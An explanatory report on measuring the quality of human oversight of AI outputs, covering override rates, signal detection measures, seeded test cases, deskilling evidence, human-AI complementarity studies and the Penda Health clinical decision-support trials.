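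Recording the type of each override and the reason for it makes the override rate more useful. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for logging work that people share with AI agents, gives an example from claims processing. A reviewer may keep the agent's decision but rewrite the explanation, or replace the decision. If reviewers keep rewriting explanations that involve one policy clause, the template may be unclear. If they keep replacing the decision, the policy may be ambiguous or the agent may lack information about the case. The ICO's *Human review* guidance asks organisations to log the reasons for overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes asking reviewers for their reasons when they agree too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

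### Decision time and agreement

Faster decisions can come from experience or from carelessness. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study of airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs. The screeners decided faster as a session went on. Their detection rate also fell during the session when they had many images to get through per minute, but not at lower workloads. A manager could not have told from decision times alone whether the speeding up was harmful.

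Decision times are most useful when they are very short. A reviewer who upholds a flag on a ten-page file after four seconds has not read the file. A long review proves less, because reviewers can spend their time on the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal the defects.

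Agreement between reviewers is just as ambiguous. Suppose two of the desk's reviewers independently read the same flagged files, each with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If both stop reading and uphold everything, they will agree on 100%. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

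The reviewers agree on 82% of files. Each upholds 31% of flags, so they would agree on about 57% of files by chance, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or 0.58. But if the model displays a score and both reviewers uphold every flag scoring above 80 and dismiss the rest, kappa is 1 even though neither has contributed anything. Agreement can also fall when the model improves. If it stops flagging the obviously sound files, only hard cases remain, and competent people disagree about those more often.

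### What child-welfare workers did with wrong scores

The override rate is far more informative when organisations can compare how often reviewers override right and wrong outputs, but they rarely know which outputs were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could make this comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* because of a software fault.

Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. Some of the highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. For a time, faulty database queries fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. Researchers later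 recalculated what the scores should have been.

Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all the cases that had it and 43% of those that should not have had it. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation ended with the agency providing services to the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same range.

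These workers were clearly not following the score blindly. The overall override rate of 34% could not have shown this. They were worse at catching overestimates, since they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases and showed little sign of noticing overestimates below the top scores. The recalculated score is a better estimate of risk but can still be wrong about a child, so a worker might have had good reason to investigate a case with a low one. Most of the errors in the scores were small.

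De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers coped, but they suggest two likely reasons. The workers could still look up the original records, which contained the correct information, and had learned the job before the model was introduced. Staff hired afterwards would lack that experience.

### Separating skill from reluctance

If the desk knows the right answer for enough flagged files, it can calculate each reviewer's detection and false alarm rates. It needs both rates. Hofer and Schwaninger point out in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that an anxious screener can achieve a high detection rate by rejecting most bags, which causes long queues at the checkpoint.

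Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of the reviewer's skill and a measure of their willingness to uphold a flag. It assumes that each file arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who upholds a flag when that suspicion passes a threshold. Bad files arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the levels overlap. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the reviewer's threshold, measured from halfway between the averages.

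*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. For the desk's usual reviewer, with rates of 90% and 10%, *d′* is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and *c* is 0. The table compares this reviewer with three others and shows the results if each handled all 670 flags.

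| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Real errors upheld | Sound files wrongly upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 162 | 49 |
| Reluctant | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 | 108 | 5 |
| Eager | 99% | 40% | 2.58 | −1.04 | 178 | 196 |
| Less skilled | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 126 | 147 |

The reluctant reviewer distinguishes bad files from sound ones as well as the usual reviewer does, but wants more evidence before upholding a flag. As a result, the reluctant reviewer misses more errors than the less skilled one, and a manager who looked only at detection rates would send the reluctant one for training first. A course on spotting faulty claims would be largely wasted on this reviewer. The manager would do better to explain how much a missed error costs the desk, or to find out whether the reviewer gets into trouble for upholding flags.

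The less skilled reviewer may need training, but a low *d′* can have other causes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Even an able reviewer will have a low *d′* if they can't open the supporting documents or if their mind wanders because the work is dull.

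Reviewers can also notice a mistake and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so anyone looking only at revisions would have concluded that they could barely tell right ratings from wrong ones.

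No single value of *c* is right for every desk. Under the theory's assumptions, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is:

best *c* = ln[(sound files ÷ bad files) × (cost of wrongly upholding ÷ cost of missing)] ÷ *d′*

The desk's flagged files include 490 sound ones and 180 bad ones. If missing an error and wrongly upholding a flag are equally serious, the best criterion for the usual reviewer is ln(2.72) ÷ 2.56 = 0.39, so the reviewer should be slightly reluctant to uphold flags. If missing an error is ten times as serious, the best criterion is −0.51, and the reviewer should be fairly eager to uphold them.

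The same distinction applies when the checker is a model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations, each with an account of how another model had supposedly reached it. The accounts varied in detail, but the checkers caught almost every planted error at every level. However, the most susceptible checker's criterion shifted as the accounts became more elaborate. It went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, with no decline in its ability to catch errors.

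The formula for *d′* assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for bad and sound files. Several studies of X-ray screening cast doubt on this, and Buser prefers a related measure, *d*ₐ, which allows the spreads to differ:

*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(detection rate) − *s* × *z*(false alarm rate)]

The ratio *s* is the spread for harmless items divided by the spread for dangerous ones, and recent studies of X-ray images found it to be about 0.6. If it were also 0.6 at the desk, the usual reviewer would score 2.49 and the reluctant one 2.00, so they would no longer be equally skilled. The desk can estimate *s* by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. Hofer and Schwaninger did this with 62 people searching for bombs in X-ray images, found that the answers did not fit normal curves at all, and recommended reporting a second measure, *A′*, alongside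 *d′*. The usual reviewer also scores higher on *A′*, at 0.94 to 0.89. The desk should therefore be wary of small differences in *d′* between people whose criteria are far apart.

In a small sample, a reviewer may catch every bad file, and *z*(100%) is infinite. The standard correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98%.

### Seeded cases

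To calculate these rates, the desk needs files with known answers, and the most direct way to get them is to plant some. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection. As a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A message also appears when a screener fails to respond to a projected image in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

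The system records each projected item as caught or missed. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many European airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores are good enough for this, using about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Under guidelines for psychological tests, reliability should be at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for an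 individual. The table shows how many projected images each screener had to see in six months to reach these levels.

| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw an average of about 345 projected images every six months. In the last half-year, 82% of them saw too few to reach a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw the 728 needed for 0.9. The number needed had doubled because screeners were catching so many of the projected items that their scores hardly differed. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

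Reliability rose with the number of images just as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82.

A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Those who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of finding an item were nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in their projected-image score. But screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a screener who scores 90% on projected images will probably catch fewer than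 90% of real items. The scores are better for ranking screeners or following them over time than for estimating how many prohibited items get through.

The airport's data also had no usable false alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags each screener rejected, but many of those bags contained oversized liquids or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Nobody can calculate *d′* without a false alarm rate. The claims desk can avoid this problem by planting sound files as well as bad ones among its flagged files.

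The desk will still need time to measure a reviewer precisely. Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so the reviewer could be matching the desk's usual 90% or missing two errors in five. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. If the desk has five reviewers, each reads about 134 flagged files a week. If 3% of those contain a seeded error, each reviewer sees about four a week and takes nearly six months to reach 100. The five together reach 100 in five weeks, so the desk can measure the group's catch rate much sooner than any one reviewer's.

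### Rare targets and long sessions

People are more likely to miss something if it seldom appears. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute this to a shift in criterion, where screeners who almost never see a weapon demand more evidence before reporting one. One purpose of threat image projection is to counter this by showing screeners weapons more often.

The desk's reviewers are fairly safe from this, because 27% of the flags they see are right, but the auditor who checks the unflagged files is at risk. Only 20 of those 9,330 files contain an error, about one in 470, and an auditor who stops expecting errors will make the model look better than it is. Adding ten known errors to the 300 files in each weekly audit would help keep the auditor alert and would measure how many errors the auditor misses. The desk would leave the planted errors out of its estimate of the model's misses. In an advising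 loop, where a person sees every output, rarity becomes a bigger problem as the model improves, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes.

Long sessions have less effect on screeners' performance than airport rules imply. The European Union allows screeners to examine images for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit that Buser thinks probably came from older laboratory research on vigilance. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners worked for an hour, either without breaks or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Both groups maintained their performance, although their criterion shifted. In the four-month field study, where sessions lasted up to an hour, the detection rate fell with time only under a high workload. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The results varied a good deal between individuals and may not apply to reading insurance files, but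 they are a reason to monitor the number of cases per minute as well as the length of the shift.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with a model for long enough may get worse at working without it. This matters when the model fails and people have to take over, and in audits, which depend on people who can find errors unaided.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the system was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95%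 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, once the centres had the AI system, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so the doctors could not have saved the easier patients for unaided examinations. But the comparison between the periods before and after AI was introduced was not randomised. Sánchez notes that a seasonal change, a different mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the fall.

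A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
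| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

These results may be consistent with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, and some of its inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors may also have improved with practice over the years of the trial, which could have hidden a loss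 of skill.

Most reviewers, like those in the Polish study, will have a model available nearly all the time. Because the evidence is divided, an organisation is better off measuring its own staff. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the model and periodic tests of how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. Each month, the claims desk could give every reviewer a batch of files with the flags removed and a few known errors included. The results would be much easier to interpret with a baseline, which the desk can only collect before it introduces the model.

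### Objections to seeded cases

Reviewers may recognise the seeded cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a random sample of 600 projected images. The screeners saw visual flaws in 24% of them, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. Recognising test images inflates the scores and could teach screeners to look for flawed images instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic, and the covert tests support this view. The claims desk has an easier task because it can take real files in which an auditor has confirmed an error, change the names and dates, and retire each one after a few uses. It must also make sure that nobody pays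 or refuses a claim because of a seeded file.

Seeding also puts staff under surveillance. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and a reviewer could reasonably object to losing pay for catching 16 of 20 seeded cases. Given the reliability figures, a few dozen seeded cases per person cannot support decisions about individuals, so the desk should use the scores to judge the group or to decide whom to offer help, and should tell reviewers this in advance. Seeded cases can also protect reviewers, since a manager who has no better evidence will judge them by override rates and decision times. Staff are still under surveillance, though, and the organisation could later decide to use the scores it already holds for discipline.

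When people have a reason to raise a score, it soon stops measuring what it did before. If the desk rewards detection alone, reviewers can improve their results by upholding nearly everything. Counting false alarms as well prevents this, because *d′* does not rise when a reviewer merely becomes more willing to uphold. The override rate is an especially bad target. A company worried that its reviews will count as rubber-stamping could tell reviewers to override one output in twenty, and they could comply without reading anything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures, since a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Reading cases is slow, but a reviewer who overrides outputs to meet a quota will have trouble explaining why those particular outputs were wrong.

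## Measuring the pair: whether people and AI together do better

To find out whether combining a person and a model is worthwhile, an organisation needs to measure how the person alone, the model alone, and both together perform on the same kind of case. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. Many researchers call synergy complementarity. A study that doesn't test the model alone can show only augmentation.

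In one example, a research team ran the same experiment on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

### Complementarity at the claims desk

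Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at the claims desk because the desk's two kinds of mistake have different costs. The desk refuses a claim when reviewers uphold its flag, so wrongly upholding a flag is a false refusal. Without reviewers, the desk would refuse all 670 flagged claims. Reviewers prevent 441 false refusals but miss 18 claims that the model correctly flagged. They therefore help only if a miss costs less than 24.5 times as much as a false refusal (441 ÷ 18).

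Including the reviewers' time lowers that limit. If reading a file counts as a tenth of a false refusal, reading 670 files counts as 67 false refusals, and the limit falls to (441 − 67) ÷ 18 = 20.8.

To test for complementarity, the desk also needs to know how reviewers would do without the model. Suppose that reviewers reading all 10,000 files unaided would catch 150 of the 200 errors and wrongly refuse 294 sound claims. The table gives the weighted total of mistakes per week, counting each false refusal as 1 and leaving out reading time.

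| | Errors missed | False refusals | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50 | 294 | 794 | 2,794 |
| Model alone | 20 | 490 | 690 | 1,490 |
| Both | 38 | 49 | 429 | 1,949 |

The two columns differ only in how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, not in anyone's skill. If a miss is ten times as bad, the pair is complementary, meaning it does better than either the reviewers or the model alone. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the pair still beats the reviewers, but the desk would do better to let the model decide alone.

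The desk could also reduce false refusals without reviewers by making the model's threshold stricter. If the model's scores follow the normal curves behind *d′*, a threshold that allowed only 49 false refusals would catch about 127 errors. The pair catches 162 with the same number of false refusals, so adding reviewers catches about 35 more errors than a stricter threshold would.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

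A person over-relies on a model by following its advice when the advice is wrong, and under-relies on it by rejecting advice that is right. To measure both, the desk has to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. It could, for example, give reviewers 1,000 old files with known answers and have them record a decision on each file before and after seeing the model's advice.

| Reviewer's first answer | Model's answer | Files | Right after advice |
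|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | 700 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |
| **All files** | | 1,000 | 860 |

The reviewers alone are right on 800 files, the model on 850 and the pair on 860. The over-reliance rate is 30 of 100, or 30%, and the under-reliance rate is 60 of 150, or 40%. The table also shows where the pair's advantage comes from:

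gain over the reviewer = good advice accepted − bad advice accepted = 90 − 30 = 60

gain over the model = bad advice rejected − good advice rejected = 70 − 60 = 10

If these reviewers always knew which answer to trust, they would get 950 right. The share of answers they change, like the override rate, is a poor measure of how well they choose. They changed their answer on 48% of the files where they disagreed with the model. If they had picked those files at random, they would have been right on about 824, fewer than the model alone got right.

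The best possible result depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap. If the reviewers had been wrong on every file that the model got wrong, they could never have corrected it, and even perfect judgement would only have matched its 850. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) formalises this, mainly in terms of each party's accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how well each party's confidence separates the two possible answers.

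The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from either alone, because the two made systematically different errors. But pooling independent answers rules out over-reliance, which can occur when one person weighs a model's advice.

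Asking reviewers for a first answer may make them more attached to their own opinion than they are in ordinary work, so the test could overstate under-reliance.

### What the experiments have found

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. On average, pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

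The pair's relative performance depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

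Most of those systems predate generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, but more recent evidence does not show the problem fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and pool experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

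That second figure rests on only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of the result in any one workplace, and leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the pair has to beat the higher of the two solo scores. When the person and the model score about equally, the higher score is probably partly due to luck.

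Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

An organisation whose model outperforms its reviewers should therefore not assume that letting them overrule it will improve accuracy. If the organisation still needs a person for legal or safety reasons, it cannot choose the model alone, and augmentation is the more useful measure.

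### AI Consult and the "left in red" rate

El Arab and colleagues found little mature evidence from clinical AI in routine use. One exception is AI Consult, a system at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

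Whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for checking. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

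AI Consult has no numerical threshold. Its written instructions define each colour and give examples, so Penda tuned the system by rewriting those instructions. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and diagnose patients. It relaxed the standard for the patient's history after early versions raised red alerts over details that its clinicians did not normally record. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the system also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Other fixes were to the software. In one version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check on a half-written note, which could raise another red alert.

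From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, logging alerts that nobody saw. Managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was red. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed.

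Shadow mode, which hid the alerts from one group of clinicians, made the share of visits ending in red much easier to interpret. At first, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound, and began a campaign in which colleagues coached one another and each clinician received their own rate and a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. The share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid some mistakes before the system flagged them.

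Running a safety system in shadow mode raises an ethical problem because it hides alerts from clinicians. One patient in the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the system had logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the other group died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably. Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable.

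### What physicians found in the records

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The paper gives the study's total as 39,849 visits, but its counts of 20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without add up to 39,579. The higher total probably comes from miswriting the first count as 20,859, the number that OpenAI gives. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several of its authors.

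The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians with AI Consult during the main period of the study. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, rated the visits using the same instructions as the physicians.

| Type of error | Physicians' ratings (95% interval) | GPT-4.1's ratings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22 to 41) | 47% (43 to 50) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 10% (7 to 13) |
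| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 19% (16 to 23) |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 22% (19 to 24) |

The physicians' figures amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

At least two things could explain why GPT-4.1 found larger reductions than the physicians did for history-taking and treatment. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29), and random rating mistakes make a real difference between groups look smaller. Clinicians had also revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model before another graded them, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the model's estimate. The model agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, but this does not show why the estimates differed, and validating a model as a grader takes further tests.

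The left-in-red rate can also be tested against the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, by the colour of the last check in that category.

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours track errors in everything except the choice of tests. But they are far from conclusive for a single visit, since a third of the treatments that ended in green still contained an error.

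Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later, more rigorous test of patient outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

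Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinicians saw far more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. An invented example with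 two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with AI at each clinic, but more common with AI overall, because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. The trial's adjusted analysis gives a better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, and results at 14 of the 16 clinics were in the same direction. The estimated effect was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range, from 13 fewer to 1 more, is still compatible with no benefit.

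The records improved much more clearly. Experts rated 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

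This looks like widespread under-reliance, and much of it must have been partial. Clinicians fully followed or completely ignored the advice in only 427 cases, so in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified choices they must have followed only part of it. The review cannot measure the errors that AI Consult missed, because it covered only red alerts.

Neither Penda study tested the model alone, so they can provide evidence of augmentation but not of complementarity. Both used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

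### How many patients an outcome trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects require far more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5, a factor called the design effect. They also allowed for losing track of 10% of patients. The table applies the formula with the same allowances.

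| Reduction in failures | Failure rate | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.0% to 1.0% | about 7,700 |
| A quarter | 2.0% to 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| A tenth | 2.0% to 1.8% | about 244,000 |

The trial's own target for the first row was somewhat higher, at 9,000. Its adjusted result is close to the second row, so the trial was much too small to reliably detect the effect, even if AI Consult prevents nearly a quarter of failures.

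At the planned 90 patients per clinician, a trial of 36,000 patients would need about 400 clinicians, roughly four times as many as took part. Following the same 103 clinicians for longer would help less than recruiting more, because the design effect grows with the number of patients each clinician sees. Hospital admission or death was rarer still, affecting only 31 patients in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

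Part of the difficulty is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

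### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

Few organisations can run a trial of 36,000 people, so most will have to rely on process measures, which describe how people work rather than the outcomes. The "left in red" rate and the physicians' ratings of the records are both process measures. Relying on them is risky when the model influences the records that the raters use.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases said the feedback had helped them provide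 better care.

Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 patients from written records. These patients were chosen mainly because the clinic's physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower after the feedback. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Across all 450 patients in the main comparison, they found a drop of 1 point.

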